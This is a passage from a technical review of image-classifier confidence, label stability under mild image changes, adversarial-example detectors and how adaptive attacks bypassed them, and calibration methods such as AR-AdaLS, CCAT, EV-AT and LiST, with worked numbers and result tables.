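To prove this, suppose the original's label is "cat" and the copy's is "dog". The logit for dog must have caught up with the logit for cat, so z_dog + Δ_dog ≥ z_cat + Δ_cat. Rearranging gives

Δ_dog − Δ_cat ≥ z_cat − z_dog ≥ logit margin

The last step holds because no class is closer to "cat" than the runner-up. The left side is at most |Δ_dog| + |Δ_cat|. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² equals 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)², so it is at most 2(a² + b²). The sum is therefore at most √2 × √(Δ_dog² + Δ_cat²), which is at most √2 × ‖Δ‖ because ‖Δ‖ also includes the changes to the other logits.

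For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2, so the logits have to move by at least 1.41 to produce a tie. Lowering the logit for cat by 1 and raising the logit for dog by 1 produces a tie with a shift of exactly that length, so the factor √2 can't be any smaller. A larger shift doesn't necessarily change the answer. For example, adding 10 to all three logits moves them by 17.3 but leaves the margin and the answer unchanged.

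The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the kind of change to the image.

### When stability adds information

The logit margin can be computed from the original image alone. Stability therefore adds information only through the shifts, and only if the shifts differ between right and wrong answers with the same original logits.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images in which they don't differ:

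| Margin | Images | Share right | Labels that flip | Right among flipped | Right among stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 98% | 0 | – | 98% |
| Small | 100 | 60% | 50 | 60% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 94% | 50 | 60% | 96% |

In the last row, someone who knows the margin learns nothing more from the copies about whether an answer is right. Stable answers are right 96% of the time and flipped ones only 60%, but all the flips happen at small margins, where stable answers are also right only 60% of the time.

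Kalita and Singh prove a general version. Label stability and the change in confidence depend only on the original logits and the six shifts. If the shifts have the same distribution for right and wrong answers with the same logits, then

P(right | logits, stability) = P(right | logits)

and no score that uses stability can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score based on the logits alone. That best score is not necessarily the maximum softmax probability, so a stability score could still beat the usual measure of confidence.

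The condition was tested by sorting the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and checking, within each group, whether the logits moved further for wrong answers than for right ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, hardly better than guessing, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. The length of the shift is an imperfect measure because it includes movements that can't affect the label, such as adding the same amount to every logit. Label stability doesn't have this problem, but its AUROC within the groups was only slightly higher, at 0.535.

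### Clean images

The next table shows the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on clean images. A frozen network keeps the weights it learned on ImageNet, and Kalita and Singh trained only a final layer for the new task. The ensembles combine five such final layers, but the confidence figure listed for them is for a single layer.

| Networks | Runs | Maximum softmax probability | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
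|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixture of 13 frozen designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of final layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than the maximum softmax probability in every group. With the frozen convolutional networks, it did worse on all four datasets, by an average of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). It did better in only 6 runs with transformers and 3 with the fully trained networks.

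A warning would be most useful when the network is confident but wrong. In each run, the network answered about 600 images with a confidence of at least 0.90 and got about 15 of them wrong. On these images, label stability scored 0.508, the consistency score 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. When Kalita and Singh added label stability to a model that already used confidence and margin, the AUROC rose by only 0.001.

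Six copies give only a coarse measure of label stability, but the results at equal margins suggest that more copies would add little. The consistency score's AUROC on the fully trained networks fell from 0.903 to 0.755 as the changes to the copies grew stronger over five steps. The extra forward passes also made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

Averaging the probabilities over altered copies worked better than measuring how much the copies disagree. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.939 on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for the original image alone. On the mixture of 13 designs, averaging only matched ordinary confidence. Both scored 0.865, while the share of copies with the same label scored 0.742.

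Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the probabilities, whereas agreement is a second, noisier estimate of the same quantity. The direction of the shifts could also matter. Two images can have the same logits and shifts of the same length, but the copies of one move towards its label and those of the other move away from it. An average reflects this difference, while the test on shift lengths would miss it.

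None of the networks in the study was trained adversarially. The flip inequality holds for robust networks too, but right and wrong answers might shift differently in them, so the results don't show whether robust training makes stability a better or worse sign of correctness.

### A guarantee against flips

To use the flip inequality directly, one has to run the network on the copies to find the shifts. Kalita and Singh avoid this with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the ranks of earlier measurements. With 1,000 calibration images and an allowed error rate of β = 5%, it works as follows:

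1. For each calibration image, find the longest of the six logit shifts and multiply its length by √2.
2. Sort the 1,000 results and take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

If a certified image flips under one of the six changes, the inequality implies that √2 times its longest shift is at least its margin. This value is therefore above the threshold. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its value is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks. Only 50 of those ranks are above the threshold, so the chance that a new image is certified and also flips is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. The calibration images need no labels, and certifying a new image takes a single forward pass.

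| Allowed error β | Images certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Across 84 runs, flips among certified images were far rarer than the guarantee allows. But β limits only the share of all images that are certified and flip, so the share of certified images that flip can be much higher than β. At β = 5%, with 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified images could flip without breaking the guarantee. For frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images at that level, so the guarantee would hold even if all of them flipped. For transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the rule certified 63.5%.

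The rule selects certified images by their logit margin alone, so their high accuracy isn't evidence that stable answers tend to be correct. A threshold calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images certified less than 1% of corrupted ones.

### Noisy images

Additive noise makes networks badly over-confident. On the four kinds in CIFAR-10-C, the average confidence of the fully trained networks was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Kalita and Singh found that the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin on these four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower on blurred images. Over all 19 corruptions, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 of the maximum softmax probability.

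The blurred copy was the most useful of the six. A score based on that copy alone reached 0.878 on noisy images, while the margin reached 0.753. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Here, right and wrong answers with the same logits do shift differently.

Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine stability with confidence, using labelled examples. How much stability helped on noisy images depended on what the combined model had learned from:

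| Training images for the combined model | Gain in AUROC from adding stability |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images | 0.009 |
| All corruptions except noise | 0.002 |

The gain nearly disappears when the training images contain no noise. Training on the other groups of corruptions lowered the AUROC on blurred images by 0.046. Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency features help only when labelled examples of the same kind of damage are available. That seems slightly too strong, because their fixed consistency score, which learns nothing from labels, also beat the margin on noisy images. Someone who knows that a camera produces noisy pictures could therefore use this score without labels, but there is no reason to prefer it to ordinary confidence when the kind of damage is unknown.

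### Stable wrong answers on retinal scans

OCTMNIST is a set of small retinal scans in four classes, one for normal retinas and three for different kinds of damage. In the experiments by Kalita and Singh, a frozen ResNet-18 classified only 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but its label stability was 91.3%. Even if every label change had been on a wrong answer, the wrong answers would have stayed the same on about 77% of the copies. The stability figure is slightly inflated because rotating these tiny scans by two degrees left every pixel unchanged. Without that copy, it is 89.6%.

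The frozen network's features, which it learned from ordinary photographs, can't fully explain why stable answers can be wrong. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on retinal scans had a label stability of 95.3% but an accuracy of only 75.3%.

The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. The low recognition rate is partly due to a difference in class frequencies. In the training set, 47% of the scans are normal and 8% show drusen, while each class makes up a quarter of the test set. A network trained on few scans with drusen seldom gives that answer.

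A standard correction adds log(test frequency / training frequency) to each class's logit. This raises the logit for drusen by log(0.25/0.08) = 1.14 and lowers the logit for normal retinas by 0.64. Over 33 runs, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and the mean consistency score. However, it needs the true class frequencies in the test set, and closed only about 15% of the gap when these were estimated from unlabelled scans.

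Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set. The share of bird and cat images the network recognised fell from 77% to 9%, but the label stability for these images fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

### Easily attacked images and calibration

A high consistency score doesn't imply good calibration. Kalita and Singh trained one classifier for only 50 steps. Its average confidence was 25.5%, far below its accuracy of 79.3%, but its consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of a fully trained version.

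The size of the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer is more closely related to calibration. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for the smallest such l2 change for each test image, then sorted the images by its size into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and average confidence were both higher in the groups that needed larger changes, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group.

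The excess was generally largest for easily attacked images and close to zero for those hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that its larger training set reduces overfitting. They also trained each network several times and found that the probabilities for easily attacked images varied more between runs.

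Their method, AR-AdaLS, uses this pattern during training. It sorts the training images into ten groups by how easily an attack changes their labels, and softens the labels of each group by a different amount. The target probability for the correct class starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of validation images and updates the target for the correct class:

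new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

Suppose α is 0.1, and the validation images in the most easily attacked group have an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.65. The target then drops from 1 to 0.985. It keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy in that group.

The next table shows the expected calibration error. In the third row, the method learns a single amount of softening for all images.

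| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Fixed softening | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Learned softening, one group | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Average of several ordinary networks | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

Grouping images by how easily they can be attacked helps, since the method does better with ten groups than with one on all four datasets. Averaging ordinary networks works about as well on three of the datasets and better on ImageNet-C, but it takes several times as much computation for each new image. Temperature scaling, which only divides the logits, also does well on CIFAR-10, with an error of 0.008.

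These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kalita and Singh. Qin and colleagues found that easily attacked images are badly calibrated, but they didn't compare images with the same confidence, so stability may not carry information that confidence lacks. Suppose a network is over-confident only when its margin is small, so that it is right 55% of the time when its confidence is 0.70 and 99% of the time when its confidence is 0.99. Images with small margins are also easier to attack, so the easily attacked images would be badly calibrated even if the distance gave no information beyond the margin.

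The two studies would disagree only if, among images with a confidence of 0.80, the classifier was right much less often on the easily attacked ones than on the others. Even then, the difference could come from the kind of change each study made to the images, because Qin and colleagues searched for the most damaging change while Kalita and Singh used six mild ones. Ngnawé and colleagues found that distance and margin rank images similarly in most robust networks, which suggests that distance adds little to what the margin shows in those networks, but the other two studies used networks with ordinary training.

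The success of AR-AdaLS doesn't settle the question either. Qin and colleagues note that confidence works poorly for grouping training images, because a network is close to 100% confident on nearly all of them. Attack distances may help simply because they still differ between images that the network has memorised.

### Detecting attacks by instability

Researchers have used instability to detect adversarial examples since at least 2017. The usual reasoning is that a wrong label produced by a carefully chosen change should be easy to disturb. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified versions, made by reducing the number of brightness levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Each version's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and those for the unsimplified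 image, and the detector uses the highest score.

If the probabilities for cat, dog and frog change from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the score is 0.59. The maximum score is 2, which occurs when the probability of one class falls from 1 to 0 and that of another rises from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the best detector flagged images that scored above 1.14, a threshold chosen so that about 5% of clean images would exceed it.

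Overall, this detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The rate varied widely by attack, and the detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM makes larger changes, which mild smoothing can't undo. On MNIST, they also tried an attack designed to fool both the network and the detector. It succeeded on 68% of images when changes were unlimited, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

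In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) use a test that doesn't require the label to flip. They add noise to the image many times and measure how the gaps between logits change on average. Noise tends not to favour any class when the image is clean, but when the image has been attacked, it tends to undo part of the attack and move the logits back towards the true class.

Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has logits of 5 for dog and 3 for cat, and adding noise changes these to 4.2 and 3.6 on average. The label is still "dog", but the cat logit has risen by 1.4 relative to the dog logit. If this rise is typically 0.2 on clean pictures labelled "dog", with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 1.4 is four standard deviations above normal. The test flags the picture as an attack and gives "cat" as the likely correct label. Roth and colleagues reported detecting 99% of PGD attacks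 with about 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and claimed that even an attacker aware of the test could not evade it.

Later work contradicted such claims. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined ten detectors of various kinds and concluded that the properties supposed to distinguish adversarial examples are not inherent to them. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of known attacks easily evade the combined feature-squeezing detector with little visible distortion. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reports a way around the noise test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that another group exposed flaws in the same test using PGD with a modified objective. That group blamed the misconception that a test that catches some adversarial examples will catch all of them.

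Stability checks share a weakness because they rely on the fact that attackers normally have no reason to make a wrong answer stable. An attacker who knows that the defender checks stability can optimise for it too.

Kalita and Singh first ran ordinary PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks and measured how well several scores separate clean images from attacked ones. One, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class. Another, feature drift, measures how far the features in the last internal layer move under the six mild changes.

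| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Feature drift | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat confidence here, and it did in every run. Confidence has an AUROC below 0.5 because PGD makes the wrong answers more confident than most answers on clean images. A detector could therefore flag unusually high confidence instead. Its AUROC would be one minus the figure in the table, or 0.98 at 8/255, which is better than any of the other scores. But an attacker could easily evade this detector by stopping the attack earlier, so a high AUROC against a fixed attack proves little.

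They then gave the attack a second goal. It still raised the loss for the true label, but it also lost points if the new answer changed under the six mild changes. A weight λ sets the importance of this second goal. The test used four of the networks:

| Budget | λ | Attacks that succeed | AUROC, attacked or clean | AUROC, wrong or right among attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
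| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Detection collapses at λ = 5 because attacked images become more stable than clean ones. But at least 91% of these attacks fail, so the low AUROC mostly reflects harmless images that kept their labels. The consistency score still separates the remaining errors from correct answers fairly well. The results for λ = 1 are more worrying for a defender because, at 8/255, 86% of the attacks still succeed while the AUROC for detecting them drops from 0.76 to 0.67.

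In this experiment, the attacker could rarely make an answer both wrong and stable. However, Kalita and Singh tested only one objective with 20 steps, and they do not claim that the method is robust.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image correctly by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if we ignore the amount of computation required. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to refuse to answer.

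Suppose a detector handles a picture of a cat robustly up to a budget of ε. It labels the clean picture "cat", and for every change within ε it either answers "cat" or rejects the image. We can turn it into an ordinary classifier that handles the same picture up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that label.

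If the attacker moved the picture by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the clean picture is within the search radius of ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean picture. The detector can't give a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is "cat".

The reverse construction is itself a stability test. It uses a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and rejects an image if any change within ε/2 alters its label. If an attacker moves a picture by ε and the test accepts the result, every image within ε/2 of the attacked picture has the same label, including the point halfway between the clean and the attacked picture. That point is also within ε/2 of the clean picture, where the classifier is right, so the accepted label is correct.

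A stable answer to an attacked image is provably correct if the classifier is robust around the original image and the stability test searches for the worst change. The test rejects or mislabels every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust. With a true robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255, it would protect against attacks of up to 16/255 but reject or mislabel a quarter of the clean images. It also needs an exact search, which is impractical for deep networks. Certificates can replace that search, but they reject more images than necessary.

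Building a classifier from a detector is equally impractical, but Tramèr uses the construction to check whether published claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore either a breakthrough or was tested against weak attacks.

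Claims of this kind were made for 12 of 14 published detectors. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 under l2 attacks with a budget of 2.9, although the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 30% at half that budget. For feature squeezing, the claim was at least 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier at half the budget. The reported results for many of these detectors covered only fixed attacks. Better classifiers have appeared since, so some of the claims might look less extraordinary today.

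The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two detectors that passed. Tramèr lists it at 66% for a budget of 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier reaches at 4/255. Roth and colleagues' headline results would imply about 94%, so the 66% presumably comes from a harder test. Other researchers still found ways around the method, so a plausible claim can be wrong.

Certified results closely match the factor of two. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 implies that an impractical detector with 39% at 8/255 exists, and a practical certified detector published in 2021 reached 37%.

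## Does adversarial training make a model's confidence more trustworthy?

Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, especially when an attack makes them answer wrongly. But on clean images, their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can be further from their actual accuracy. Some newer methods train the confidence directly, but their gains often come with less robustness or result from higher accuracy rather than better confidence scores.

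### An early claim

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell recommended adversarial training to make a model's confidence more trustworthy in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017). Their method trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. They also trained each network on FGSM images so that its predictions would change smoothly around the training images. When they tested the parts of the method separately on MNIST, training on FGSM images lowered the error rate, the cross-entropy loss and the Brier score, and helped more than training on images changed in random directions.

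This is weak evidence about calibration. Cross-entropy and the Brier score tend to improve when a network makes fewer mistakes, even if its confidence doesn't match its accuracy any better. On MNIST, unlike on harder datasets, FGSM training can slightly reduce errors on clean images.

### A comparison of 71 pairs

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. They used two measures:

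over-confidence = average confidence in wrong answers

under-confidence = average of (1 − confidence) over right answers

The two are related to accuracy by

error rate × over-confidence − accuracy × under-confidence = average confidence − accuracy

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. Its average confidence then exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 × 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

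On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the robust networks were generally less confident than the ordinary ones, whether right or wrong. Under PGD attacks, the robust networks were still more confident when right than when wrong, but the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their few right ones.

The robust networks' lower confidence did not make mistakes easier to detect on clean images. Averaged over all pairs, confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary networks. For WideResNet-28-10, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.933 and two robust ones had 0.897 and 0.885. For the smaller PreActResNet-18, the ordinary network had 0.896 and the robust ones had 0.890 and 0.852. On corrupted images, confidence was mostly better at separating correct from wrong answers in the robust networks than in the ordinary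 ones, but it was worse for fog, brightness, contrast and saturation.

Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, confidence detected the errors almost as well in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks overfit to the gradient attacks they were trained on. A simpler explanation may be that the attacks stop at different points. Grabinski and colleagues describe Square Attack as changing the image until the label flips, which would leave any network with low confidence in the wrong answer. PGD keeps raising the loss after the flip, which makes an ordinary network very confident in its mistake.

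The paper also reports an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones, but 0.67 can't be the usual ECE. Most of the ordinary networks have an accuracy of about 95%, and a network that accurate has an ECE of at most 0.05 if its confidence is too high in every bin. The paper's definition allows versions that give large gaps more weight, which may explain the high figure. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the robust networks had a slightly higher ECE than the ordinary ones, 0.23 compared with 0.22. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust networks are consistently less over-confident but not always better calibrated.

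A network's design also matters. Two designs had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training, and the training didn't improve their calibration. The higher AUROCs above, 0.890 and 0.897, came from two robust networks with modified components. The first used a new way of shrinking the internal image, and the second used an adjustable activation function. There was only one network for each idea, and the first idea was the researchers' own.

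### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Adversarial training lowered confidence but worsened calibration in *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares small CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without PGD and reports how far their average confidence exceeded their accuracy. The reported figures imply that PGD training lowered average confidence from 97.7% to 94.6%. Accuracy fell further, from 93.0% to 87.0%, so the gap grew from 4.7 to 7.6 percentage points.

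The next table uses an invented example to show how confidence, calibration and error ranking can change independently. A classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and it gives one level of confidence to 500 images and another level to the other 500. The first three rows use the same two groups of images, with 490 and 410 right answers. In the last row, the groups have 460 and 440.

| Confidence levels | Average confidence | Average when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
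|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 and 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.92 and 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The classifier with levels of 0.80 and 0.60 is the least confident in its mistakes, so it would look best by the over-confidence measure, but it is the worst calibrated. The classifier with levels of 0.92 and 0.88 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the least useful for deciding which answers to check.

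### Training confidence to fall with distance

Ordinary adversarial training asks for full confidence in the true label everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) instead trained confidence to fall as the image moves away from the original, in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT). For a change δ within the budget ε, the training target is

λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

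The exponent ρ controls how fast the target flattens as the change to the image grows. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for "cat" is 1 on a clean cat picture, 0.41 after a change of ε/10, and 0.10, equivalent to a guess, after a change of ε/2. During training, the attack searches for changes that give a wrong class high confidence.

After training, the classifier refuses any image for which its confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the classifier still accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. To succeed, an attack must make the classifier give a wrong answer with enough confidence to meet the threshold.

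This approach can work against attacks that were absent from training. A network that has learned to give low confidence just outside the training images may also do so further away, whereas correct labels inside one budget are little evidence of correct labels beyond it. Stutz and colleagues trained only on l-infinity changes. When their networks could refuse to answer, they were more robust than ordinary adversarially trained networks to larger l-infinity changes and to l2, l1 and l0 attacks (an l0 attack limits the number of changed pixels). They were also more accurate on clean images. The tests included attacks designed to maximise the confidence of a wrong answer, which is the right kind of adaptive attack for this method.

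CCAT's protection depends on the network refusing to classify attacked images. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) notes that CCAT networks have low accuracy on these images. The networks are well calibrated there because their confidence is correspondingly low. Refusing attacked images is a form of detection, so by Tramèr's result, any robustness claimed at a budget of ε implies that an equally robust, though impractical, classifier exists at ε/2.

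### Refusing answers after adversarial training

A selective classifier is one that may refuse to answer. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared seven adversarial training methods as selective classifiers, using the same networks, data and training time for each. Its main measure is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). The classifier first answers only the image it is most confident about, then the top two, and so on up to the whole test set. The AUGRC is the average, across these stages, of its wrong answers as a share of all test images, so lower is better.

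This measure combines accuracy with the ranking of errors. If e is the error rate,

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

The first term remains even if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. The formula also lets us calculate the AUROC from the published accuracy and AUGRC. The next table shows the calculated AUROC for four methods on CIFAR-10, with basic image augmentation and AutoAttack at 8/255. IKL-AT is a later relative of TRADES, and EV-AT is the researchers' own method.

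| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean AUGRC | Clean AUROC | Attacked accuracy | Attacked AUGRC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.1% | 2.79% | 0.87 | 51.6% | 12.32% | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 3.83% | 0.80 | 52.9% | 12.82% | 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 3.48% | 0.81 | 56.2% | 11.27% | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 2.20% | 0.86 | 55.4% | 10.70% | 0.97 |

TRADES and IKL-AT have higher robust accuracy than PGD training but rank their errors worse. This supports the claim by Sournac and colleagues that robustness can improve while confidence becomes less useful. This may be because the penalty in TRADES doesn't use the true label, so it makes wrong answers more stable too. But EV-AT's penalty doesn't use labels either, and EV-AT ranks errors much better, so that can't be the whole explanation.

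The high AUROCs under attack may overstate how trustworthy the models' confidence is. AutoAttack only has to change the label, while an attacker facing a system that refuses uncertain answers would also try to make the model confident in the wrong label. Even against AutoAttack, refusing uncertain answers means losing many correct ones. In a test with AugMix augmentation and an allowed error rate of 5%, IKL-AT could answer only 23% of attacked images, although its label was right for 55% of all attacked images.

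### Evidential adversarial training

Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) makes the network output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the numbers α_k, and dividing α_k by their sum S gives the probability of class k. For example, α = (8, 1, 1) and α = (80, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second is based on far more evidence. The numbers α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the class probabilities themselves are.

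The training loss has three parts:

1. The classification loss for a clean image with label y is −log(α_y/S), which is the ordinary cross-entropy of the probabilities.
2. A penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes.
3. A second penalty limits how much an attack can change log α. PGD searches for the image that changes it most, much as in TRADES.

The amount of evidence affects training, but the refusal rule uses only the entropy of the average probabilities, so it treats (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) the same.

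EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.5%, averaged over four kinds of augmentation and over clean and attacked images. The strongest earlier method, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, had 70.3% and 7.7%. However, EV-AT's gain over PGD training comes from accuracy, since in the table it ranks errors only about as well as PGD training does.

EV-AT also uses adversarial weight perturbation, which the PGD and TRADES networks in the table lack. In a test with AugMix, removing the weight perturbation raised EV-AT's AUGRC from 6.7% to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of plain PGD training. Replacing the evidential loss with cross-entropy raised AUGRC to 7.9%. The weight perturbation therefore matters at least as much as the evidential loss.

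### Lipschitz scaling training

The method that Chiron and colleagues propose, Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), calibrates a network by limiting how fast its logits can change. If an l2 change of length r can move the list of logits by at most L × r, the flip inequality gives a certified radius of

logit margin / (√2 × L)

Temperature scaling changes confidence but not this radius, because it divides the margin and L by the same temperature T. Changing L during training is different, because the network then learns different weights. If L is too small, the logits can't separate the classes well and the network is under-confident. If L is large, the network can fit the training images with very large margins and becomes over-confident.

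LiST looks for the value in between. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then updates the limit:

new L = L / T

If L is 40 and the network is over-confident with T = 1.25, the new limit is 32. The process ends when L stops changing, which means T is close to 1. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same L, about 35.

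The table shows results for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5. A positive value for confidence minus accuracy means the model is over-confident.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | +4.7 | 4.7% |
| PGD | 87.0% | 61.9% | +7.6 | 7.7% |
| Fixed limit, L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | −23.0 | 23.0% |
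| Fixed limit, L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | +1.5 | 1.6% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | −0.2 | 0.8% |
| LiST, larger margins | 76.9% | 53.0% | +0.1 | 1.2% |

LiST has the best calibration, but PGD training has higher clean accuracy and is far more robust under AutoAttack. Using larger margins in LiST lowers clean accuracy by almost 10 points and still doesn't match PGD's robustness. LiST also provides provable robustness, with certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.14 of 34.5% for the standard version and 63.1% for the version with larger margins.

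The calibration comparison also favours LiST, because LiST uses held-out images to measure T while the other networks receive no correction. Temperature scaling could use the same images to calibrate the PGD network without changing any of its answers. The results therefore show that a network can learn to be calibrated during training, but they do not show that LiST is a better way to get both robustness and calibration than PGD training followed by temperature scaling.

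### Attacks that make a right answer uncertain

The network with L = 1 is wrong less often than its confidence suggests, and an attacker can cause the same problem on purpose. Cheng and colleagues call this an inverse adversarial attack. It keeps the correct label but lowers confidence, by minimising

cross-entropy with the true label + λ × cross-entropy with equal probabilities

With λ = 5 and ten classes, the minimum gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 and each other class 0.083. The first term keeps the correct class ahead, and the second evens out the other probabilities. In one ImageNet example, the classifier still labelled a photograph of a Samoyed correctly after a change of 0.03 per pixel value, but its confidence fell from 40.1% to 2.3%.

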